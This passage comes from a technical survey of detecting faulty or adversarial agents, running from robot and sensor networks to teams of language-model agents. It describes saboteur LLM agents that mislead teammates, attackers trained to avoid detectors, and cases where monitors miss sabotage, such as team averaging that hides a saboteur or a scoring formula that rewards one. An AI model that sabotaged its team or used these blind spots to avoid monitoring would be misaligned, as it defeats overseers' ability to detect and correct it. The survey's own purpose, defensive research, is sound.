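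Detection is easier than identification here too. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani show that a connectivity of k + 1 is enough for the sound robots, as a group, to detect almost any attack by k malicious robots. With two attackers, a connectivity of 3 is therefore enough for detection, while identification by the method of Pasqualetti and colleagues requires 5. The robots do not need this connectivity at every moment, because Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani count the links active over a set period.

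These results hold for almost all choices of averaging weights, and if a designer picks a bad set, a tiny random change to the weights fixes the problem with probability one. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that an agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, so their malicious agents are less powerful than Byzantine agents, which can send contradictory messages. For Byzantine agents, an older result on reaching agreement also requires that fewer than a third of all agents are bad.

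The exact identification method requires every agent to know the layout of the whole network, and it takes a lot of computation. If up to two of 20 agents could be faulty or adversarial, there are 210 possible sets of bad agents. Pasqualetti and colleagues offer a less demanding method for networks of loosely linked parts, but it detects only deviations above a certain size.

Their model also contains no noise, so the connectivity conditions determine whether perfect data would be enough to identify the faulty or adversarial agent, but not how many noisy readings another agent would need to do so.

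### Scoring neighbours by their gradients

An agent can follow the averaging rules exactly and still mislead the team by using false data. Suppose a group of sensors must find the location that best fits all their measurements without sharing them. Each sensor has a private loss function, which measures how badly a proposed location fits its own data. It repeatedly averages its proposal with those of its neighbours, then moves the result a small step in the direction that lowers its own loss. The gradient of the loss function determines the direction and length of this step.

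If an attacker feeds one sensor false measurements, the sensor pulls the team towards a wrong location. Its neighbours can't see its cost or its data, but they can infer its gradient from the proposals that it sends. Ravi and Scaglione (2019), in *Detection and Isolation of Adversaries in Decentralized Optimization for Non-Strongly Convex Objectives*, use this to give each neighbour j a score:

S(j) = (1/η²) × ‖ sum over the other neighbours ℓ of (xⱼ − x_ℓ) ‖²

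Here xⱼ is the proposal that neighbour j sends after its step, and η is the step size. Once the sensors are close to agreement, they all step from nearly the same point, so their proposals differ because their gradients differ. Dividing by η² removes the effect of the step size.

Suppose an agent compares four neighbours with gradients of −1, −1, −1 and 3. The gradients sum to zero, so the team has settled on a location, but only because one neighbour's gradient is three times as large as each of the others and opposite in sign. That neighbour's score is (−3 − 9)² = 144. Each of the others scores (1 + 3)² = 16, and the average over all four is 48. The agent cuts its link to a neighbour whose score is too high.

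The score works only if an agent can compare enough neighbours at once. With two, both get the same score. Ravi and Scaglione ask for at least four, although their condition, (d − 1)² > d for d neighbours, already holds for three. But in their algorithm, each agent keeps its proposal and sends it to only one randomly chosen neighbour per round. In a large network where all agents have the same number of neighbours, an agent would have four or more proposals to compare, including its own, in fewer than a tenth of rounds.

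Ravi and Scaglione therefore add up the scores over time. They want recent scores to count more, since the gradient estimate improves as the sensors approach agreement, but their formula gives the most weight to the earliest, least accurate scores. It multiplies the score from round t by αᵗ, with α below 1. If α is 0.9, the first score has a weight of 0.9 and the fiftieth has a weight of 0.005. Multiplying the old total by α before adding each new score would give the intended weighting.

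The method also assumes that non-faulty sensors have similar cost functions. A sensor with unusual but correct data would have an unusual gradient, the same problem Xhemrishi and colleagues had with unusual clients in federated learning. An attack requires a large gradient only if the non-faulty sensors' data determine the answer well. If they all measure east-west position accurately but north-south position poorly, an attacker can shift the answer north with a small gradient and keep a low score.

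### Comparing the plans that teammates follow

The checks described so far require numerical models of normal behaviour. Teams that follow a shared plan allow a simpler test, because their members should all be at the same stage of the plan. Kaminka and Tambe developed such a test in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), after repeated failures among simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players.

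In one failure, three helicopters were supposed to fly to a certain point, where two would land and wait while the third, the scout, flew on towards the enemy. Because of a sensor failure, one of the two that should have landed didn't detect that it had reached the point and kept flying beside the scout. None of the pilots noticed anything wrong, but a human observer could see the problem at once, since one helicopter had landed and its partner had not.

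The monitor keeps a library of plans and checks which ones fit each agent's visible behaviour. If the agents appear to be following different plans, it raises an alarm. This method needs no messages, which is useful because the radio had broken down in some of the recorded failures.

Monitoring is difficult because one action can fit several plans. Suppose the scout misses the waypoint and flies on under the old plan while the other two helicopters land. An outside monitor sees two helicopters on the ground and one flying forward, as it would if everything had gone well. A monitor that assumes agreement whenever the behaviour allows it will miss this failure, while one that assumes disagreement will catch it but also raise false alarms.

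A detection method is sound if every alarm corresponds to a real failure, and complete if every failure causes an alarm. Kaminka and Tambe proved that, with uncertain observations, their central monitor can be sound or complete but not both, even if it watches every agent and considers several explanations for each one's behaviour.

They also proved that a simpler method achieves both when the team members monitor each other. Each agent knows its own plan and has to guess only those of its teammates. In the example, the scout knows it is still on the way to the point. It sees the others land, which doesn't fit that plan, and detects the failure that the outside monitor could not. Kaminka and Tambe found that each agent needs to consider only one explanation of its teammates' behaviour, even a wrong one, and to watch only certain key agents. Here, these are the two that land, since the scout's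 behaviour looks the same under both plans.

These guarantees cover only disagreements between agents. In Kaminka and Tambe's preliminary count, at least 30% of the reported failures involved broken agreements. If all three helicopters miss the point, they still agree and no alarm sounds, although the mission is failing. A comparison with expected progress would catch this. An alarm also shows only that two agents disagree, so finding out which one is wrong takes a separate diagnosis. In the scout's case, the faulty agent itself raises the alarm, which a hijacked scout would not do.

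### Predicting the actions of trained agents

Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have no written plan, and nobody has an equation for their behaviour. A monitor can instead learn to predict it. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent train a neural network that predicts a teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. The network gives a probability for every possible action. The agent then computes a normality score for its teammate:

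score = average over time of log [ p(action taken) / p(most likely action) ]

If the most likely action has a probability of 0.6 and the teammate takes it, that step scores log(0.6/0.6) = 0. If the teammate takes an action with a probability of 0.06 instead, the step scores log(0.06/0.6) = −2.3. Dividing by the highest probability avoids penalizing the teammate when the network has no clear prediction. For example, if five actions each have a probability of 0.2, all of them score 0. The agent raises an alarm when the average score falls below a threshold.

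Because 0 is the highest possible score, an agent that always takes the most likely action looks perfectly normal. This test can therefore miss a fault that makes an agent more predictable than it should be.

Kazari and colleagues tested the scheme in two StarCraft battles, a hunting game and a food-gathering game, with teams of three to ten agents and one victim. They report the AUC (the area under the curve of detections against false alarms), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC was between 0.979 and 1 when the attacker controlled the victim's actions directly, and between 0.873 and 0.999 when the attacker falsified the victim's observations.

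Detection was also fast in the ten-agent battle, which lasts up to 150 steps. The detectors took fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Attacks that began partway through took up to about 20 steps to detect, because the detectors' averages still included the earlier normal behaviour. In the hunting game, detection took a larger share of the 25 steps, since the hunters' first moves are nearly random and reveal little.

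Kazari and colleagues then trained an attacker that had access to the predictions and the thresholds. They rewarded it for harming the team and penalized it for suspicious actions. In the battles and the hunting game, the attacks that were harder to detect did less damage. In the food-gathering game, however, one attack did as much damage as an unrestrained attack, and the detectors caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may see too little of what their teammates see to predict them well, or that the task may depend on such exact cooperation that a slight change in one agent's behaviour ruins it.

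The scheme needs a separate network for each ordered pair of agents, so a team of 20 needs 380. In the tests, Kazari and colleagues trained the networks on 20,000 episodes after the agents had finished learning. If the agents continue to learn, the predictions go out of date.

Others have since used the same principle in different settings. Wenger and colleagues' detector for hostile robots scores each movement by its likelihood. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a test that compares a language model's internal activations with a normal pattern. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with the false alarms that build up when a monitor tests the same agent repeatedly. It uses a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the observed actions under some alternative behaviour by their probability under the correct policy.

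Suppose a sound agent takes the expected action 80% of the time, and the alternative is an agent that does so half the time. Each expected action multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each unexpected one multiplies it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Four unexpected actions in a row raise it from 1 to 39. For a sound agent, the probability that the ratio ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitor runs. However, the monitor needs the correct policy to compute the ratio. A learned prediction could replace that policy, but the guarantee would no longer hold exactly.

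### Finding bad traffic signals

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested detection on simulated grids of 25 and 100 traffic lights. Each light is a trained agent that sees its local queues, receives information from its neighbours, and chooses which directions get a green light. A low reward at one junction is weak evidence that its agent is faulty or adversarial, because the congestion may have spread from elsewhere.

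The detector uses a complete record of each light's observations, actions and rewards. It sorts all the observations into eight typical traffic states, then draws a graph for each light showing how it moves between combinations of state and action. A stuck light produces an unusually simple graph. The detector also measures how far the trained lights' probabilities of communicating with each neighbour are from a default of 0.2.

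Murimi combines this evidence using Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each agent from the rest. An unusual agent usually takes only a few splits.

Murimi simulated four attacks on 10%, 20% or 30% of the lights. The bad lights inverted their queue readings, added random noise to them, always gave the same direction a green light, or coordinated to aim for the same phase. The table gives the average AUC over the three percentages. "Combined" is the version of BARD-MARL that puts all the evidence into one Isolation Forest.

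| Method | 25 lights, all attacks | 100 lights, inverted readings | 100 lights, noise | 100 lights, fixed phase | 100 lights, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.581 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| Behaviour graphs only | 0.579 | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| Communication probabilities only | 0.467 | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| Unusual observations | 0.462 | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.705 | 0.713 |
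| Lowest reward | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Random choice | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.497 |

The combined detector works for stuck and coordinated lights on the large grid. Nearly all of its success against these attacks comes from the behaviour graphs, since adding the communication probabilities raises the AUC by only about 0.01. On the small grid, the combined detector is not much better than chance. Murimi tested a message-consistency baseline on three attacks there, and the baseline averaged an AUC of 0.632, compared with 0.612 for the combined detector. On the large grid, a simple search for unusual observations did better than the combined detector against inverted and noisy readings.

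The communication probabilities do worse than guessing on the large grid. An AUC of 0.34 means the bad lights usually look less suspicious than the good ones. Reversing the score would give 0.66, but an operator could not know in advance that it needed reversing.

The AUC can also make a detector seem less likely to accuse sound agents than it is. Murimi told the detector what share of the lights was bad, and it flagged that share. With 10 bad lights out of 100, it flagged 10, so precision (the share of flagged lights that are bad), recall (the share of bad lights that it flags) and F1, which combines the two, are all equal. Murimi reports an F1 of 0.76 for a fixed phase and 0.78 for coordinated lights, so about eight of the ten flagged lights were bad. The AUC was 0.982 in both cases. On the small grid, the two best results had AUCs of 0.843 and 0.917 but F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.48. Real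 operators would not know the share of bad agents and would also have to choose a threshold.

BARD-MARL and the scheme by Kazari and colleagues both need a record of each agent's actions, so neither can work from the team reward alone. The closest Murimi comes to a team-level test is the baseline that flags the lights with the lowest rewards, which scores exactly 0.500 in every condition. Murimi does not explain this score, but it would result if every light received the same shared reward, because all the lights would then be tied.

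### Nine observations against 180

The advantage of observing agents individually is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team's total is the sum of 20 agents' outputs. The outputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one agent's output shifts by 1.

The average of n observations of that agent has a standard error of 1/√n, so the shift equals three standard errors after 9 observations. The total has a standard deviation of √20 because it contains the noise of all 20 agents. The average of n totals has a standard error of √(20/n), so the same shift equals three standard errors after 180 observations. With one observation a minute, the local check takes 9 minutes and the team-level check takes three hours.

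This comparison slightly favors the local check, which runs 20 tests, each of which can raise a false alarm. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate the same requires a limit of about 3.8 standard errors for each agent, which takes 15 observations. The local check is then 12 times as fast as the total, instead of 20 times.

The advantage can also grow, disappear or reverse under other assumptions. The table gives the number of observations needed for a shift of three standard errors. Only the second row includes the correction for 20 tests.

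| Situation | Observations of the one agent | Observations of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 9 | 180 |
| Independent noise, corrected for 20 tests | 15 | 180 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between agents' noise | 9 | 522 |
| Correlation of −0.05 between agents' noise | 9 | 9 |
| Individual readings have an added error of 5 standard deviations | 234 | 180 |
| Five agents shift together | 9 | 8 |
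| The agent looks normal but costs the team 8 units | Never enough | 3 |

Noise that affects all agents in the same way, such as glare, adds up in the team total and makes a fault harder to detect there. A local monitor can remove much of this noise by comparing each agent with the average of the others. If the agents instead share a fixed amount of work, one does less whenever another does more, and these variations partly cancel in the total. The total can then reveal a shift as quickly as a local check, unless the teammates also make up for the fault.

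When local sensors are poor, checking the total works better than checking each agent, provided that the monitor can measure the total directly and accurately. The two methods break even when the sensor error is about 4.4 times the agent's normal variation. A weather disturbance or a bad software update may also affect several agents at once. Their shifts then add up in the total, while each local test measures only one agent's shift.

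In the last row, the agent does nothing unusual by local standards. For example, two robots may search the same room, each at the normal speed and with a normal number of readings. If a robot normally contributes 8 units, the team loses 8, and three observations of the team total are enough to detect the problem. No number of observations of either robot alone would reveal it. The food-gathering attack that Kazari and colleagues trained comes close to this case, because it did the maximum damage but the local detectors usually missed it.

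These figures come from arithmetic, not from a trial. None of the experiments described so far compares the delays and misses of a local check and a team-level check on the same faults at the same false-alarm rate. Gupta and colleagues compared the team total with individual contributions, but both are team-level signals. Kazari and colleagues measured how attacks affected team performance but did not use team performance to detect them.

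### An alarm from the team, then a check on each agent

The two approaches differ in what they require and in what they miss.

| | Local checks | Team-level checks |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Each agent's states, actions or messages, and a model of normal behaviour | A measure of the team's result and a prediction of it, plus individual contributions to name a culprit |
| Communication | Detailed records from every agent, or exchanges between neighbours | One number for the team or one per agent |
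| Delay, for one agent in 20 that shifts by one standard deviation | 9 to 15 observations | 180 observations of the total |
| Faults seen | Unusual behaviour, even before it affects the task | Harm to the task, even if every agent looks normal |
| Faults missed | Normal-looking behaviour that harms the task, and errors that all agents share | Damage that has not yet affected the task, and losses that teammates make up for |

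A designer can combine team-level and local checks by monitoring the total and checking each agent when the total triggers an alarm. In the example with 20 agents, the total needs 180 observations before the shift reaches three standard errors. If each agent has stored its own data for that period, the monitor can retrieve 180 observations of every agent. The same shift equals 13 standard errors in the faulty agent's record, so the monitor can set a very strict limit for the local check and still identify the faulty agent, with almost no risk of flagging a sound one.

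This also reduces communication. If each of the 20 agents sends a detailed record every minute, the monitor receives 28,800 records a day. If the total instead raises one alarm a day and the monitor then retrieves three hours of records from every agent, it receives 3,600. The local check can also clear the agents after a false alarm from the total.

Waiting for the team-level alarm lets the fault continue for three hours, when a constant local check could have found it in 15 minutes. Some faults need to be found sooner. A spacecraft's position, for example, needs a constant check because of the risk of collision, while a slow loss of image quality can wait for the alarm. If an attacker might alter an agent's stored data, the monitor should instead use neighbouring agents' records of that agent's behaviour.

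When the total stays low but the local checks find nothing unusual, either the prediction is wrong or an agent is harming the task in a way those checks miss. The monitor then has to re-examine the agents' contributions, or change which agents take part and see whether the result improves.

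## Teams of language models

A team of language models gives a monitor less information than a formation of spacecraft does. The team often produces only a single pass or fail result at the end of a run, and no equation predicts how well it should do on a new task. The agents also work from one another's text, so a false statement by one can spread to all the others' work. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such teams, describes how an error can become hard to trace to its source after several rounds of messages.

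A single failure is weak evidence of a bad agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 380 ordinary runs of three agent systems, 220 of which failed. The normal pass rate was only 42%, so a monitor would have to compare pass rates over many tasks. If a bad agent halved the rate to 21%, the monitor would need about 35 tasks of similar difficulty to detect the drop with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate.

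Like the spacecraft total, the pass rate doesn't show which agent is responsible, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*. It can signal a problem, but identifying the agent requires the log, the written record of what each agent did.

### The decisive error

Failure attribution is the task of finding, after a failed run, which agent made the decisive error and at which step, where a step is one turn by one agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a decisive error. A step contains one if the run would succeed after correcting that step and continuing from there. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

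Suppose a team has to work out the age of a bridge. At step 2, a web searcher misreads the opening year 1932 as 1923. At step 3, a calculator subtracts correctly but gets the wrong age because its input was wrong. At step 4, a checker approves the result, and at step 5 a writer submits it. If step 2 were corrected, the team would submit the right age, so the searcher made the decisive error.

Chen and colleagues define responsibility differently. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they regard the run as recoverable until that agent fails to do so. Under this rule, the decisive error is the checker's approval at step 4. Either answer could help a developer repair the team after an honest mistake. But this rule is risky if the searcher falsified the year on purpose, because a developer who followed it would still blame the checker and leave the saboteur in the team.

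*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures often allow several reasonable attributions, and that scoring against a single correct answer makes language models look worse at the task than they are. Experts disagreed somewhat in the first round of labelling by Chen and colleagues. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step. The experts then settled the uncertain cases together.

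### What the benchmarks measure

Most work on attribution starts from Who&When (2025), the benchmark Ge and colleagues used to test FAMAS. Of its 184 failed runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles, and 126 from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. The tasks are questions for a general assistant, and many require web searches. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) notes that the definition of a decisive error depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the experts who labelled the runs judged this by reading the logs.

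Researchers report step accuracy, the share of runs in which a method finds the exact step, and agent accuracy, the share in which it finds the right agent. Finding the agent is easier, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, because an agent may act many times and choosing any of its steps identifies it. The teams are also small. *POIROT* (2026) used 121 of the CaptainAgent runs, 23 with two agents, 89 with three and 9 with four, so picking an agent at random would be right 36% of the time.

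The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which agent is at fault. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, the model named the right agent in 48% of the Magentic-One runs and 60% of the CaptainAgent runs. It found the right step in only 5% and 16% of them, respectively, while random choice found it in 19% of the CaptainAgent runs.

One reason is that the Who&When logs contain only what the agents wrote, without the instructions and messages they received. An agent that searched for the wrong year may have misread its instructions or followed wrong ones. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the cases were impossible to attribute reliably from such logs. They therefore built TraceElephant from 220 failed runs, recording each agent's full input, output and tool use, as well as the design of the team. Forty-four of the runs come from SWE-Agent, a single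 programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components.

The table shows how accuracy changed when Chen and colleagues withheld parts of the record from a language-model investigator that could search the log. "Team design" covers the agents' set-up and the structure of the system.

| Available record | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
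| Without team design | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that the full record improves agent accuracy by 22% and step accuracy by 76%, and conclude that finding the step depends more on complete information than finding the agent does. Those gains are relative, and in percentage points they are almost the same, at 12 and 13. Even with the full record, the investigator picked the wrong step in 70% of cases.

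The investigator did slightly better when it could restart the system from a suspected step and test a correction. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more cases out of 220, and agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. In all these tests, the investigator had the correct answer to the task. Without it, the version that could restart the system had a step accuracy of 27.6% and an agent accuracy of 60.6%.

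A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids expert labelling by inserting an error at a known step of each run. According to *CatchBench* (2026), it contains 12,326 of these runs from 26 sources. Inserted errors can leave clues unrelated to the failure, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports such clues in Who&When Pro. In *BLADE* (2026), the experimenters had to remove data from the files because it gave away where the error was.

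These benchmarks test identification but not detection. *CatchBench* notes that Who&When Pro uses only runs that have already failed and sets no limit on false alarms. A method that always names an agent would name one even after a successful run. The errors in these benchmarks are also mostly honest or inserted. A web-search agent that misreads a date has no reason to hide the mistake, but a saboteur can write a convincing explanation, quote a page that doesn't exist, or steer a teammate into making the visible mistake.

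### Testing hypotheses about the error

Attribution methods differ mainly in what they look for in the log. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies errors before attributing them to agents. It turns each error type on a fixed list into a statement about the whole run, such as "some agent departed from the task requirements". A language model checks whether the log supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. For each supported statement, the model then identifies the agent or agents responsible.

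With six agents and ten error types, a method that looks for the agent and the error together has 60 pairs to consider. VerifyMAS first checks the run for each of the ten error types, then looks for the agents responsible only for the errors it found. Checking for errors first also helps with those that no single agent's messages reveal. If a planner asks for prices in euros and a searcher returns correct prices in dollars, each message looks reasonable alone, and the mistake is visible only when the model compares them.

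Qiao and colleagues also trained models for this task. Their training examples included errors that the log clearly ruled out and errors that resembled the real one but lacked evidence, so that the models would learn not to accept every plausible accusation. They report improvements with several language models on Who&When and Aegis-Bench, a benchmark labelled by agent and error type. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* describes the scoring in Aegis as too lenient.

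The method can find only the types of error on its list, and it identifies an agent and an error but not the step where the error occurred. A supported statement doesn't show that the error determined the outcome, since the team may have corrected it later.

### Reconstructing causes and intermediate goals

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which turns the log of a run into a graph. CHIEF divides the run into subtasks, summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links any two steps where one used the other's result.

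A language model then writes a "virtual oracle" for each subtask, which describes success by stating the goal, the preconditions, the relevant evidence, and the criteria for an acceptable result. In the bridge example, the oracle for the search subtask might require a year that matches the cited page. CHIEF works backwards from the last subtask, compares each result with its oracle, and narrows the possible sources of the failure to the agents and steps that fall short.

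CHIEF next separates causes from consequences. If a suspect step received good information and produced a bad result, the error began there. If its input was already bad, CHIEF traces the links back to the first step that turned good information into bad. When agents repeat themselves, it attributes the failure to the planner if the planner kept giving the same command despite errors, and to the agent carrying out the commands if the planner tried new approaches that kept failing. It excludes any mistake the team later corrected.

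The oracles give an expected result for each part of the task, which a pass or fail result does not. They serve the same purpose as the planned fall in H in the spacecraft inspection, but they come from a language model's judgement instead of a simulation. The model also sees the remaining part of the failed log when it writes the oracles, so a mistake in the log could affect the oracles used to judge it.

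### Following an error through the run

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer, and traces the information in it back through every step that supplied it. A language model then goes through those steps in time order and marks where a deviation began and where agents passed it on, changed it, or corrected it. In the bridge example, EMFA would go back from the writer to the calculator and the searcher, mark the wrong year at step 2 as the start of the deviation, and mark the calculation at step 3 as passing it on.

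Some runs fail without any false information, for example because a web searcher keeps clicking on a dead link until time runs out. EMFA looks for these loops separately and picks the earliest step that started the loop or kept it going. Each of the two searches yields up to two suspects. For each suspect, the model then judges whether a small correction would have made the run succeed.

Liao and colleagues tested the two searches by removing one at a time.

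| Version of EMFA | Magentic-One runs: agent | Magentic-One runs: step | CaptainAgent runs: agent | CaptainAgent runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Without loops | 55.2% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Without spreading errors | 27.6% | 1.7% | 21.4% | 13.5% |
| Language model picks suspects directly | 53.4% | 19.0% | 42.1% | 29.4% |

Both searches clearly contribute, but EMFA never reruns the team to check its conclusion. It also applies fixed rules for assigning blame, such as how to divide it between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that followed it. Some of its accuracy may come from these rules matching the experts' conventions.

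### Current accuracy

The table gives the highest accuracy reported for the methods described here and for ASCon (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a neural network trained on labelled logs. ASCon combines information about each step with information about the agent that took it.

| Test set | Highest agent accuracy | Highest step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 Magentic-One runs | 77.6% (CHIEF) | 32.8% (EMFA) |
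| Who&When, 126 CaptainAgent runs | 76.8% (CHIEF) | 52.0% (CHIEF) |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | 66.7% (investigator with restarts) | 33.3% (investigator with restarts) |
| TracerTraj, runs on code, maths and general agent tasks | 81.0% (ASCon) | 63.3% (ASCon) |

The figures for CHIEF come from Wang and colleagues. Liao and colleagues list lower ones, with agent accuracies of 72.4% and 68.8% and a step accuracy of 45.6% on the CaptainAgent runs. By their figures, EMFA finds the step more often than CHIEF on both parts of Who&When, though the difference on the Magentic-One runs is only two logs out of 58.

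ASCon's scores are the highest, but a trained network may do worse on a team unlike those in its training data. Asking a language model directly gave 59.8% and 20.5% on the same test set.

Faulty steps are harder to find in long logs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the original Who&When results, in which step accuracy averaged about 15% for runs of 10 steps and fell almost to zero for runs near 100 steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shortens what the model has to read with a filter that picks out unusual parts of a run and passes on only those. The filter raised agent accuracy by 11.2% and step accuracy by 7.7% across six attribution methods.

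### Credibility scores from the team's reward

An operator who runs the same agents on many tasks need not settle each failure separately. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, keep a running score for each agent, much as SMTFL does in federated learning. After each task, they update the score by

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

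Here r is the team's reward, from −1 for a misleading answer to +1 for a good one, and η sets how fast the scores change. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced the answer. Every agent starts with a score of 0.5, and the team gives more weight to higher-scoring agents when it combines their answers.

In the invented example below, η is 0.5. Agents A and B are honest. Agent C tries to mislead the team and succeeds in rounds 1 and 3.

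| Round | Reward | Contributions of A, B and C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

In round 1, for example, C's score becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.35. After three rounds, C's share of the weight has dropped from 33% to 21%. B is honest, but its score has also fallen below its starting value because it influenced two wrong answers. The rule doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from sabotage, so a low score is a reason to investigate an agent but not proof of bad intent.

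As with Wenger and colleagues' averaging rule, an attacker can build up a good record before attacking. If an agent contributes 0.5 to each of four good answers, its score would rise from 0.5 to 1.22. The score should stay between 0 and 1, but the formula has no upper limit, so the software has to impose one. Even with the score capped at 1, it would then take four failures with a contribution of 0.6 each to bring the score below 0.25, compared with two for a new agent.

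A language model can estimate each agent's contribution by reading the conversation and judging the agent's influence. When the agents don't communicate and a formula combines their answers, Ebrahimi and colleagues use Shapley values instead. But an agent that lowers the reward has a negative Shapley value. When the team fails, the reward r is also negative, so the product of the two is positive and the saboteur's score rises.

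Suppose two honest agents each have a Shapley value of 0.1 and a saboteur has −0.8, which gives a reward r of −0.6. With η at 0.5, the formula as printed raises the saboteur from 0.5 to 0.62 and lowers each honest agent from 0.5 to 0.485. The Shapley value already has the sign of the agent's effect on the team, so using it alone, without multiplying by r, would lower the saboteur to 0.30 and raise each honest agent to 0.525.

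Guo and colleagues instead read each role's contribution from the log. When training a team, they penalize each role by the fraction of its own work that caused a failure. A role that created four parts of a workflow, one of which caused the failure, gets a penalty of 0.25. This avoids blaming every role for a failed run, but it depends on finding the part that caused the failure, which is again an attribution problem.

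Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their scores on teams of five small language models, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the teams' answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the scores raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5 models from 65% to 75.5%. Results also improved for most other combinations of model, task and communication pattern. One team of Mistral models did 7 percentage points worse on research questions, although Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The tests measured the quality of the teams' answers, so they don't show how often an alarm would have identified the right agents.

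### When the team absorbs a saboteur

A score based on reward can fall only if the saboteur damages the result. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found that a saboteur may do little damage. Their teams ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds and then took a majority vote. The team's error was the sum of the differences between each item's position in its ranking and in an expert's.

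In the sabotage test, one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to harm the team's performance, while the others had no special information. The teams' rankings became only slightly worse across both tasks and several team sizes. The researchers suggest that the agents' habit of compromising diluted the bad advice. The same habit hurt teams that included an expert, because the other members averaged the expert's view with their own even when they knew who the expert was.

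Averaging shows how a team can absorb an extreme opinion. Suppose three members rank the items correctly from 1 to 15 and the saboteur reverses the order. The item that belongs in position i gets an average position of

(3i + 16 − i) / 4 = i/2 + 4

This average still increases with i, so the team ranks all 15 items correctly and its error is zero, even though the saboteur's own ranking has an error of 112, the largest possible. A monitor that watched only the team's result could not detect the saboteur. Credibility scores based on that result would reward the saboteur for any contribution, however small.

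The team has lost its safety margin. If a second member also reverses the ranking, every item gets an average position of 8 and the order disappears. The operator might learn of the first saboteur only when the second one joins. To find the first one earlier, the monitor needs each member's own ranking. Pappu and colleagues collected these before each discussion, and a completely reversed ranking would stand out among them.

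Their result covers crude sabotage of ranking tasks in teams of older, relatively small models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini). The teams also lacked expert information, so their rankings were presumably imperfect before the saboteur joined. A subtler saboteur might move a few important items by two places and attract less resistance. Other tasks leave less room for compromise, since a team can't average a right and a wrong line of code. In the tests by Ebrahimi and colleagues, saboteurs were also in the majority.

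### Detecting sabotage from activations

Like other local checks, a test of the models' internal workings can raise an alarm before the team's result suffers. AcMAS, the detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, reads a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it produces text. It takes those from the network's last layer at the end of each response and compares their pattern with the average pattern from normal runs:

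deviation = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An agent's deviation is 1 minus its similarity to the normal pattern, so a similarity of 0.95 gives a deviation of 0.05. If the similarity drops to 0.60, the deviation rises to 0.40, and a threshold of 0.20 would flag the agent. The designers set the actual threshold on validation data to balance false alarms against misses.

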